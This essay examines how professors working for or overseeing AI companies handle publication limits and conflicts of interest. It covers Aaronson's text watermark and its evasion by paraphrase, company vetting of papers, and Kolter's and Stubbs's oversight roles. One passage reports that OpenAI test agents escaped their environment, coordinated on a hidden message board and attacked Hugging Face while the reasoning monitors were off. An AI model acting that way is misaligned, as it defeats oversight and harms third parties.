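The second token is chosen, although the model gave it a lower probability, because its random number was high. The exponent keeps this from happening too often. If the second token's number had also been 0.5, its result would have been only 0.10. Over many draws, the first token is chosen 70% of the time and the second 30%, exactly as with ordinary random picking, so the watermark does not make the writing any worse. Aaronson says people found this the most counterintuitive part.

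To check a text, OpenAI would need only the text and the key, not the prompt or even the model. A program recalculates r for each token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1−r)), which is large when r is close to 1. In the example, the second token adds 2.30, whereas the first would have added 0.69. If a person wrote the text, the values of r are random and the average is 1 per token. If the server wrote it, the chosen tokens tend to have high values of r, so the average is higher. For a long series of choices like the one in the table, it would be about 1.45. With ten equally likely candidates at every step, it would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9.

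Many tokens in real text are nearly certain and add almost no signal. If the average per token in a watermarked essay were only 1.2, a 400-token essay would have a total of about 480. An ordinary text of that length would have a total of about 400, with a standard deviation of 20, and its chance of reaching 480 would be less than one in 10,000. This fits Aaronson's report that a working prototype, built by the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner, needed a few hundred tokens to get a reasonable signal.

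The watermark survives small edits because each value of r depends only on a short run of tokens. If a student deletes a sentence, the other sentences still count toward detection. A thorough rewrite removes the watermark, and a student can get one by having another AI paraphrase the essay, or by asking for the essay in French and putting the result through a translation program.

### Published, but not used

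Aaronson described the idea and the prototype in the November 2022 lecture. He gave the rule only for tokens with equal probabilities, called the general case "a little more technical", and said he was excited to share details soon. He kept speaking publicly about the watermark while he was on leave, including at the UT Austin Machine Learning Laboratory's *2023 Machine Learning Laboratory Public Lecture with Scott Aaronson* (2023). His slides for a May 2023 talk, *Reform AI Alignment* (2023), list both affiliations, "UT Austin / OpenAI". In a November 2024 webinar, *AI Safety and Theoretical Computer Science* (2024), after his leave had ended, he promised the audience the basic mathematics.

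Meanwhile, others were publishing full papers. In January 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland released a different watermark. It uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and makes the green tokens slightly more likely. A detector then checks whether the text contains more green tokens than chance would produce. This method is easier to explain than Aaronson's rule, but it alters the model's probabilities, which can make the text slightly worse. In October 2024 Google DeepMind described SynthID-Text, its own watermark, in *Nature*, after a trial on about 20 million responses from its Gemini model. The system draws several candidate tokens and runs a knockout tournament between them, with secret pseudorandom scores deciding each match.

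There is no evidence that Maryland had a full paper out first because of OpenAI. Aaronson is open about being slow to write things up, and he took more than a month to post a talk he gave in October 2025. The watermark was also easy for a company to let him discuss. It sits outside the model, so he could explain it without revealing how OpenAI trained anything, and its security depends on keeping the key secret, not the method.

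OpenAI never used the watermark. Aaronson says in *Theory and AI Alignment*, his October 2025 talk, that the company worried, among other things, that customers would hate the idea and leave for a competitor. OpenAI gave different reasons in a 2024 blog post. It said that people could get around a watermark by translating or rewording the text, and that watermarking might stigmatise those who use AI to help them write in a second language. Both accounts could well be true. Google did put a watermark in Gemini that Aaronson calls "extremely similar" to his, so at least one company evidently found the commercial risk acceptable. But Google makes people apply to use the detector and, according to Aaronson, has been stingy about granting access. A student using Gemini is therefore much less likely to be caught than if every teacher had the detector.

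OpenAI gave Aaronson, a visiting professor, considerable freedom to publish a safety method and then declined to adopt it. Publication still helped, because outsiders knew the tool existed and could ask why the company was not using it. After returning to his university, Aaronson was also free enough to give an unflattering explanation of the company's decision.

The leave changed his research in the way universities hope for when they approve leave. In 2022 he expected to return to "quantum stuff", but he now has a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, to build a group at Austin that applies theoretical computer science to alignment. In late 2025 he was recruiting doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers for the group, and had recently written a paper with an undergraduate, John Dunbar, on when it makes sense to ask whether a neural network's behaviour is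 a coincidence.

### Trade secrets

Aaronson mainly had to keep quiet about products. Companies can also delay a paper so that competitors do not benefit from it, or block it because they dislike what it found. Asking what would satisfy the company's reviewers often distinguishes these motives. An author can remove a trade secret, or wait six months if the company wants a head start, but neither concession will help if the paper's main finding is that the company's product is harmful.

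Most professors would expect companies to protect trade secrets, but there is disagreement about how much control over publication this justifies. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict control over what outside evaluators of their models could publish. Reuters relied on two people who knew about the talks. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them, and OpenAI had said much the same.

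Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and the evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. These rules are for outsiders, and a professor on the payroll probably has less bargaining power than an evaluation firm. But OpenAI's practice of letting authors mention large cuts would suit employees' papers too, since readers would know that something is missing while the details stayed secret.

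Anthropic also withholds some research on principle. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, the company said it generally does not publish work on making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress across the field. A safety professor might agree with this policy and still find it restrictive, because a better understanding of how a model works can often be used to improve it.

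### Delay

The best evidence of deliberate delay concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers. It cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the aim was to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and that researchers needed several approvals.

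The seven sources are anonymous, but their agreement about the procedure is fairly convincing. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the chief executive of the Norwegian company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the change marked the end of an era of openness. She doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as readily. Small companies such as hers benefit when large ones publish, but she may still be right.

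It is unclear how many safety papers the embargo affects. A tenured professor can usually wait six months, but a doctoral student who is a co-author may not be able to, because a paper she finishes in November and cannot show anybody until May will miss most of that year's academic hiring. An embargo also does more harm when the subject changes quickly, because a warning about a flaw in a current model is much less useful after the company has replaced the model.

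### Unwelcome findings

The most serious accusation is that companies suppress research. It is also the hardest to prove, because outsiders cannot read the papers a company has blocked. Undisclosed interests are easier to investigate because researchers can look for them in published papers.

Some of the evidence comes from the same Financial Times report. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Protecting Google's inventions does not explain either case very well. A paper on a flaw in a competitor's model reveals nothing about how to build Gemini. Finding such flaws in any company's models is a large part of safety researchers' work.

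Google has also been moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs, as Blueprint for Free Speech describes in *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Critics fear that the team will lose access and independence. Their concern is about future research and is not evidence that Google has blocked any.

The main dispute at OpenAI has been about economics. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four anonymous sources, that the company had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. The sources said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of those who left was Tom Cunningham, in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing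 Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". He went to the evaluator METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

OpenAI answered that it had only widened the team's scope. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as point out problems. That is a reasonable goal for a company, but it is not quite a denial, because a team building solutions may well have less time to point out problems.

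OpenAI has since published at least one alarming result. Its economists estimated that 18% of jobs face a high near-term risk from AI, according to National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* describes the company's role as identifying economic changes and sharing the data widely. So OpenAI has no general ban on publishing bad news about jobs, but it may still have dropped other papers. The 18% estimate also, in a way, promotes AI by suggesting that it is powerful. Pamela Mishkin, who led the economic research team for a time and left in May 2026, told Tiku that AI companies sometimes focus on a future in which AI automates every worker and pay less attention to duller harms, such as jobs getting worse for the people who keep them.

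The economists had once belonged to a policy team under Miles Brundage. He left in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team (Fortune, 2024). Brundage wrote in his farewell post that the company's constraints on publishing had become too much for him. He thought some constraints were reasonable in industry, and he had helped write OpenAI's own policies. I give his testimony more weight than the anonymous complaints because he put his name to it and acknowledged the company's side.

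Much less is public about how Anthropic reviews its employees' papers. The company publishes some unflattering results, such as the paper on many-shot jailbreaking, which showed how to get past the safety training of its own models. Jack Clark, who runs its internal think tank, said on a podcast in May 2026 that Anthropic's research helps "produce better data for the world" even when the findings are negative, according to Tiku. Papers like these show what Anthropic will tolerate, but a company could publish only the weaknesses it knows how to reduce.

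There is also little public evidence about Meta's current practice. Jitendra Malik said in 2018, before Meta reorganised its AI work, that the company did not stop its researchers from publishing unflattering results. But Tiku notes that over the past decade, employees of social platforms, including Facebook and YouTube, have alleged or leaked evidence that their companies withheld research on possible harm to users from the public. That research was about social media, and Meta's current reviewers of AI papers may behave differently.

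Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, made the broadest accusation. He told Tiku in a July 2026 Washington Post article that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new tech employers had forbidden them to publish. He did not really blame the companies, because "they're not in the business of truth-telling", and he compared them to Exxon, which he said would not let an employee write whatever he liked about climate change.

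Carson declined to name the firms. Without a firm, an author or a title, nobody can check whether the papers contained trade secrets or were just bad. He chairs a political fund-raising group backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI companies, which gives him a reason to be discreet but hardly one to invent the story. The papers were about policy, so they are weak evidence about technical safety research. His account suggests that blocking publication doesn't always keep a paper secret, since the authors were willing to show him their work.

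In the article, the companies commented in general terms and did not answer Carson directly. A Google spokesperson said that "society needs more research and data". Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, who is on leave from Duke University, had written that publishing quickly helps policymakers act while they still can. None of them said their company had never blocked a paper for its conclusions.

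### Criticism after leaving

Besides reviewing the work a researcher does for it before publication, a company can restrict the researcher's opinions with a non-disparagement clause, which can last much longer. In November 2026 The Washington Post reported that staff at Google DeepMind were petitioning against a clause in their contracts that forbids them to criticise the company, even after they leave. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of employees in London joined a discussion of it.

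Google told the Post that it did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left and had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". It had started leaving the clause out of new contracts but had not changed the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. One employee replied that if Google could not enforce the clause, its purpose was to "basically intimidate people". OpenAI had retreated from a similar practice in 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign its agreement for departing employees.

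Such a clause could matter more to a returning professor than any embargo, because it would apply to lectures, blog posts and advice to governments. Tenure gives little protection here, because a university that promises not to dismiss a professor for criticising Google still cannot stop Google from suing. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026 over Google's contracts with Israel and the US military, had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but she told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that the risk of a lawsuit was different.

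Liguori spoke out anyway, and within weeks a Google executive told staff in Britain that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticise the company. That promise would help a professor who takes leave to work at Google and then returns to a university, but not one who works at both at the same time, because that professor is still a Google employee.

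## Zico Kolter and Christopher Stubbs: professors who oversee AI companies

At least two professors have some power over what an AI company does. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University chairs the committee that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, belongs to the trust that can choose most of Anthropic's directors. Both still work at their universities, where people rely on their judgement about students, colleagues and AI products. Because a personal stake could bias that judgement, conflict of interest matters more in their cases than the hours they spend away from campus.

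### Kolter's four jobs

OpenAI (2024) announced in August that Kolter would join its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He was already director of Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, and much of his research is about making AI systems hard to trick. By November 2025 he was leading the committee, which had four members and could halt a release, according to an Associated Press interview in Fortune (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already left it. Kolter said that the committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only threats to human survival.

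Kolter lists two more jobs on his website. He is a chief expert at the engineering company Bosch, and a co-founder and chief technical adviser of Gray Swan, an AI security firm, but Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* calls him the firm's chief scientist. The firm attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, partly through a network of more than 23,000 people who try to break models, and it sells protection against such attacks. It says its customers include "the frontier labs" building AI.

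Kolter's most obvious conflict of interest comes from Gray Swan, which he co-founded. A co-founder normally owns a good part of the company, and Kolter's committee judges whether OpenAI has tested its models well enough. He is judging his own firm's work if OpenAI buys tests from Gray Swan, or a competitor's if it buys them elsewhere. If OpenAI's rivals are Gray Swan customers, he has an interest in their business while he receives confidential information about OpenAI's.

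Kolter's stake in Gray Swan would probably make him ask for more testing of the kind that Gray Swan sells. That testing may be useful, but a company can neglect other safeguards while it pays outsiders to attack its models. A stake in OpenAI's success, or loyalty to colleagues there, would push him towards approving a release, but the two biases would not neatly cancel out.

### What OpenAI promised two states

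A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a mission written into its charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, each set conditions for not objecting to the change.

Under the agreement the California Attorney General (2025) signed, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the company. A contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions.

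The agreement names Kolter as chair. The chair sits on the nonprofit's board but cannot be a director of the company. He may still attend all the company's board and committee meetings, and must receive the regular board papers. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out nearly the same terms and says Kolter will be chair "initially".

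These are unusually strong powers for a part-time overseer, but the California agreement has a gap in how it deals with outside interests. Most of the company's directors must have no relationship that could compromise their judgement, and the company's board decides who meets that test. Kolter is not one of those directors, so the test does not apply to him. OpenAI must also have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, which presumably do cover him, but the agreement does not specify their contents. It keeps the chair free of a duty to make money for OpenAI's shareholders, but leaves the conflict posed by a stake in a supplier to the company's own rules.

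The agreement also requires OpenAI to notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, but it doesn't require anyone to tell the state when the committee uses that authority or decides against using it.

### The committee in 2026

Some of the best evidence about the committee comes from Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee had delayed others by asking for more data before its final review. He also said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that want OpenAI held to its charitable mission, quotes the transcript.

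This shows that the committee's power is real. OpenAI may not have resisted because it accepts the committee's authority, or because the committee asked only for delays that the company did not much mind. The campaigners point out that the public does not know when or why the committee asked for them.

Two months later OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop them, and the company's monitors of the agents' reasoning did not run on those tests. OpenAI researchers later reported that agents had been using an internal message board since 12 May, the day Kolter testified.

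The models were still in testing, so a veto over releases could not have prevented this attack. But the committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. It also found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. If it had none, a few part-time directors depended on the company for information about its failures.

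An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and the committee, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI questions, including one about the committee. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by 10 September, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). His silence may be a director's ordinary caution during an investigation, but it leaves outsiders with little information because he is the person whose independence the two states had relied on.

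The committee gained a second safety specialist that month, Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. In October Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed a letter to the committee and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. The committee relies on employees for warnings, so it has good reason to care about that fear, whatever the merits of the dismissals.

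On 16 November California sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, on whose board Kolter sits. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight", and that it has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also quotes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which it attributes to current and former employees. The same words appear in Christiano's statement, so the state is using a committee member's warning in its case against the nonprofit he helps to govern.

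No court has ruled on these allegations, but they make Kolter's position harder. A frank public account of what the committee knew could help the public judge its work, but it could also help the state win its case against the Foundation, so he now has a non-financial reason to say little.

Kolter is less entangled in OpenAI's business than many of his fellow directors. Not For Private Gain counts commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the ten people on the Foundation's board before Christiano joined. Three of the six run companies that are OpenAI customers. It does not include Kolter among the six, which seems too generous because Gray Swan sells services to the same market.

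### Stubbs, Harvard and Anthropic

Christopher Stubbs is known for helping to discover that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. He was Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024, then advised its Faculty of Arts and Sciences on generative AI. He helped its members get access to leading models, including Anthropic's Claude, and helped write guidance on using them. Most of these dates come from the Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

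| 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a member of Harvard's highest governing body, joins Anthropic's trust |
| August | Cuéllar leaves the trust to become an Anthropic executive |
| 1 October | Harvard announces that Stubbs is stepping down as adviser and names Douglas Finkbeiner as his successor |
| 21 October | Anthropic announces that Stubbs has joined the trust |

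Stubbs therefore gave up the advisory post before Anthropic announced his new one, which was the right order. But he keeps his seat on the faculty's committee on generative AI. Finkbeiner, an astronomer and physicist, had spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic.

When Anthropic first approached Stubbs matters more than the 20 days between the two announcements. If the company approached him while he was still comparing Claude with its competitors, he might have wanted, even without noticing it, to stay on good terms with it. If the approach came after he had finished advising Harvard on AI models, his advice was free of this conflict. Neither the Crimson nor Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, gives the date.

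Stubbs declined to comment to the Crimson and referred its questions to Anthropic. A spokesperson for the faculty did not immediately respond. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, praised his "intellectual honesty, rigor, and commitment to the truth", and Stubbs said that, as a grandfather, he wanted to help ensure that AI benefits humanity in the long term. None of the statements Kahn quotes mentions Harvard's use of Claude. Referring the questions to Anthropic was also odd, since Harvard is mainly responsible for managing the conflict.

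### What the trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. It also advises the company's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks. It holds a special class of stock that carries votes but has no economic value. When Anthropic first described the trust, it called the trustees "financially disinterested". When it announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, it said that the trustees hold no equity.

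One of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous author loops (2026). That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties, so the trust would not have a working majority until it filled the seat. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so Anthropic's managers cannot simply replace a trustee they dislike.

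However, Fortune (2026) reports that a supermajority of investors, meaning some share well above half, can end the arrangement. The trust's designers write in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the required share grows over time. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check the details. Those details may become important soon, because Anthropic was preparing to go public when Stubbs joined, reportedly at a value that could exceed $2 trillion.

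Stubbs has less direct power than Kolter. He is one of four trustees, with a fifth seat empty, and can help choose directors but cannot hold back a model himself. If Anthropic were about to release a dangerous model, the trust could advise against it and, if that failed, replace some of the board, but the release could easily happen first.

### The judgements that others rely on

Professors make many judgements that a company role could affect. The table shows how a conflict of interest could arise for each man. It is not evidence that either has judged anything unfairly.

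| Judgement | Kolter | Stubbs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grading and supervision | A student finds an embarrassing flaw in an OpenAI model, or builds a rival to Gray Swan's product | A student's project finds Claude unreliable for physics |
| Hiring | A candidate has publicly criticised OpenAI or works with a competitor | A candidate's research depends on one company's models |
| Buying software | His department chooses between ChatGPT and other systems, or buys security tools | His committee advises the faculty on Claude and its rivals |
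| Peer review | A paper attacks OpenAI's safeguards or proposes a better test than Gray Swan's | A paper compares how consistently different models answer scientific questions |
| Advice to government | A proposed law would make outside testing compulsory | A government agency asks about the risks of using Anthropic's models |

For Kolter, hiring and peer review are probably the most serious of these conflicts. He runs a department in a field where many good candidates have worked for OpenAI or its competitors, and he is an expert on the kind of paper his firm's business depends on. A rejected candidate could rarely tell whether the conflict had affected the decision.

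Harvard's software purchases matter most in Stubbs's case. Harvard said in September that it was investing $150 million in research and infrastructure. It will distribute $100 million directly to its schools, and part of the remaining $50 million will pay for wider access to commercial AI models. A trustee without shares doesn't profit when Harvard buys Claude, but he has agreed to help the company succeed at its mission and hears its leaders explain their plans. After a year of that, few people could compare its product with a competitor's impartially.

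Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. Its advice could affect Anthropic a good deal. In February 2026 President Trump ordered an end to Anthropic's government contracts, and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to a Fortune headline that Not For Private Gain cites. If JASON studied whether the armed forces should depend on one company's models, Stubbs would know the subject well but have an obvious conflict of interest.

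The conflict can also work in the opposite direction. Harvard's researchers benefit from good access to Claude, and Stubbs says he uses AI tools in his research every day. An overseer whose colleagues depend on a company may be slower to challenge it. Kolter could face a similar conflict because some of his students will want jobs at OpenAI.

### What research papers reveal

Readers of AI papers often cannot see such stakes. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) examined papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. It counted a paper as having a conflict if at least one author had an industry affiliation. About 28% of the papers did, and by 2024 the share was more than one in three.

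This measure overcounts conflicts of interest because it includes papers that an author's company job is unlikely to bias, such as a Google employee's paper on Finnish grammar. It also misses some conflicts. If a professor with shares in an AI company lists only a university affiliation, the paper looks purely academic. These undeclared interests add up quickly when papers have several authors. If, to use an invented figure, one university author in 20 had such a stake and co-authors were a random mixture, about 19% of papers with four university authors would include at least one such person, and the study would miss all of those papers.

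Counting declared funding has a similar weakness. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* used funding information for papers at ten leading AI conferences and found that industry-funded work is more insular. Such information can identify a company grant to a laboratory, but not the professor's stock options or board seat. Neither method can show whether a conflict changed a paper's conclusions.

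NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires authors to disclose more than their affiliations. They must also declare the paper's funding and their competing interests, including related financial activities outside the work itself. The declaration appears in the acknowledgements of the final version, where it can help readers. Authors leave it out of the version that reviewers read because it could reveal who wrote the paper, so the people who decide whether to accept it do not know about those interests.

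The rule also doesn't help much with a reviewer's own interests. Conferences generally don't let reviewers assess papers by recent co-authors or people at the same institution. That would stop Kolter from reviewing a paper from Carnegie Mellon, or one from OpenAI if he had registered the connection, but he could still review a paper from another university on a method that could put Gray Swan out of business, unless he told the organisers about the conflict.

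### Disclosure and recusal

Kolter already discloses his four main roles on his website, and a Carnegie Mellon University page also mentions Gray Swan. Disclosure takes little effort and lets students and journalists ask better questions. But readers still can't tell how much to discount a judgement, especially if they don't know the size of the stake.

Disclosure is more useful when people can also inspect the judgement. A reader who knows that an author owns shares in an AI company can rerun the author's experiment. But the decisions of Kolter's committee are mostly secret, so knowing about Gray Swan doesn't help anyone find out whether it affected them. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to publish when and how the committee has required safeguards or delayed a model. That would do more for public confidence than adding another disclosure to Kolter's biography. Christiano similarly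 says in his statement that the world should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

Christiano provides a strict example of recusal, which means stepping out of a decision. He is also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in this government post he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusal from all evaluations matters because a harsh report on a competitor could help OpenAI as much as a favorable report on OpenAI. It also removes a large part of his government work, since he had spent much of it evaluating models.

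Kolter could step out when OpenAI chooses a testing firm, and the other committee members could easily manage without him. He could not step out of every discussion about whether the tests were good enough, because judging that is much of the committee's job. Stubbs would have to stay out of all comparisons between suppliers on Harvard's committee, not just discussions of Claude, because he could also affect Claude's chances by criticising ChatGPT. The committee could still use his experience on questions such as how to make AI-assisted research reproducible, which he has written about.

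### Divestment and separate roles

Divestment means giving up the financial stake. Anthropic's trust requires something like it from the start, which is the clearest advantage of Stubbs's position over that of a professor with stock options. A trustee loses no money if a director they voted for delays a profitable model.

But a person without shares can still hope for a job. Cuéllar went from overseeing Anthropic to working for it within eight months of joining the trust. Nothing suggests that he was lenient as a trustee in order to get the post, but other trustees now know that such a move is possible. A rule against joining the company for about two years after leaving the trust would deal with the problem. Anthropic would lose a few good candidates, but its trustees' independence would be easier to believe in.

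Divestment would be harder for Kolter, because shares in a private firm are difficult to sell. He would probably have to give up his role at Gray Swan too, since a chief scientist cares about his firm's success even if he owns no shares. A less drastic option is for Gray Swan to refuse work from OpenAI while he chairs the committee. This would remove the most direct conflict, but he would still have an interest in the market for testing.

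Separating roles works best when one person would otherwise have to represent two conflicting interests in the same decision. The agreement with California separates them by keeping the chair off the company's board. It also gave the Foundation a year to have at least one more director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano, who joined as a non-voting observer at the company, appears to fill that seat. The drawback is that neither he nor the chair can vote on the company's budget or on who runs it, so they depend on the committee's own powers.

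Harvard only partly separated Stubbs's roles. It could easily go further and let him advise on research practice while somebody else recommends what to buy, but that other person may be hard to find. Finkbeiner has just come back from a year with Anthropic, and Cuéllar, now an Anthropic executive, had sat on the university's highest governing body since 2019. Harvard needs at least one adviser who understands these models well and has never worked for, or overseen, a company that sells them.

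## The leaves of 2026 and whether professors come back

Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal on 23 July 2026. Minutes later he told a press conference that he would soon start work in OpenAI's safety division, Tiku reports.

News outlets then disagreed about whether he had given up his university post. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reported that he would leave the university within weeks and head to San Francisco. Tiku listed him among professors on leave. In September Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, wrote that he "took a leave" and still called him a Toronto professor. Tiku and Hemmadi are almost certainly right, because BetaKit's wording could also describe the start of a leave, and Tsimerman did not mention resigning in the remarks that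 Tiku quotes. None of the three gives the length of the leave.

*他们为什么都去了 AI Lab*, a Chinese analysis of why leading researchers join AI companies, points out that news stories lump together resignations, leaves, part-time jobs and visiting posts, which makes the moves look more permanent than they are. But a leave can also turn into a resignation.

### Why Tsimerman went

According to BetaKit, Tsimerman told the Toronto Star that no question today matters more than AI safety, and that he could work on it best from inside a machine learning laboratory. He had already co-written a 2025 paper on "omnicidal" futures, in which AI kills most or all of humanity. He thinks mathematicians can help explain how systems of many AI agents behave, and can look for proofs that such systems will not act in unintended ways.

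He also had doubts about staying in mathematics. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), published on the morning of the award, he predicted that within two years AI would be better at mathematics than mathematicians. He enjoys solving hard problems and being the first to do it, so he was unsure whether the work would still mean enough to him. He had already stopped taking graduate students because he feared that a student who began a conventional project now would be preparing for a career that might not exist.

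His leave disrupted his department at Toronto less than most leaves would, because he was not taking new students. The department had also managed without him the previous academic year, when he was at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The leave may have been harder on any students he already had.

It is hard to guess whether Tsimerman will come back. When Scott Aaronson took leave from Texas, he expected to return to quantum computing, and the field was still there in 2024, but Tsimerman thinks his own field is in jeopardy. He has also quit something he excelled at before, giving up mathematics competitions after a perfect score at the 2004 International Mathematical Olympiad because he reasoned that he could only spoil his record. On the other hand, he tried finance as a graduate student, with a two-month internship at the trading firm Jane Street and a part-time job at another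 investment firm, and went back to mathematics because research was freer.

In September he also became scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. According to Hemmadi, it will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with the developers of the most advanced models. Its initial funding is $10 million from Coefficient Giving, which also funds Aaronson's group at Austin. Most of the visitors will presumably return to their universities to teach after the semester. If the scheme works, it will give them some of what a company post offers without a long absence. Tsimerman now has a university post, a company job and an institute to direct, and it is not clear how he divides his time between the company and the institute.

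### How earlier leaves turned out

Ben Levinstein took leave from the University of Illinois to work at Anthropic, then left the university. Illinois had a little time to plan for his departure. Levinstein, a philosopher, works on decision theory and the philosophy of AI. He co-wrote a 2023 paper arguing that existing methods could not reliably detect lies in language models, so it is fair to count him as a safety researcher. When Leiter Reports announced the move, its author asked whether a tenured philosopher had ever left academia for an AI company before. Readers suggested Joshua Cohen, who went from Stanford to Apple's internal university, and Lisa Miracchi Titus, who gave up a tenured post to work at Meta, so there were precedents, though perhaps not many.

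Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at MIT, left OpenAI in May 2026. He had set up its Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks before release, and OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning in 2024. AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, which relays a report by The Verge, dates the move to "last summer", which would mean 2025. But The Information covered the move within about a week and wrote that he had set up the team "last year", and OpenAI announced the team in October 2023.

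He therefore led the safety team for less than a year and stayed at OpenAI for almost two more. The company told staff that he would have a "bigger role within the research organization". A person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new job looked much less prominent than the old one. He left after nearly three years at OpenAI and said he would start a venture on the economic implications of AI. It is unclear whether he will also return to MIT.

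A university can grant a professor leave for safety work, but it cannot make the company keep the professor on that work. Improving models' reasoning, for example, may help safety in some ways, but it mainly makes the models more capable. If a department approves a leave because its students will benefit from what the professor learns about safety, it should ask at each renewal what the professor is now working on.

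The table adds the other safety researchers in earlier sections who went on leave to a company before 2026.

| Professor | University | Company | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scott Aaronson | UT Austin | OpenAI | Back at the university since 2024 |
| Boaz Barak | Harvard | OpenAI | Part time at both since autumn 2025 |
| Ben Levinstein | Illinois | Anthropic | Left the university for the company |
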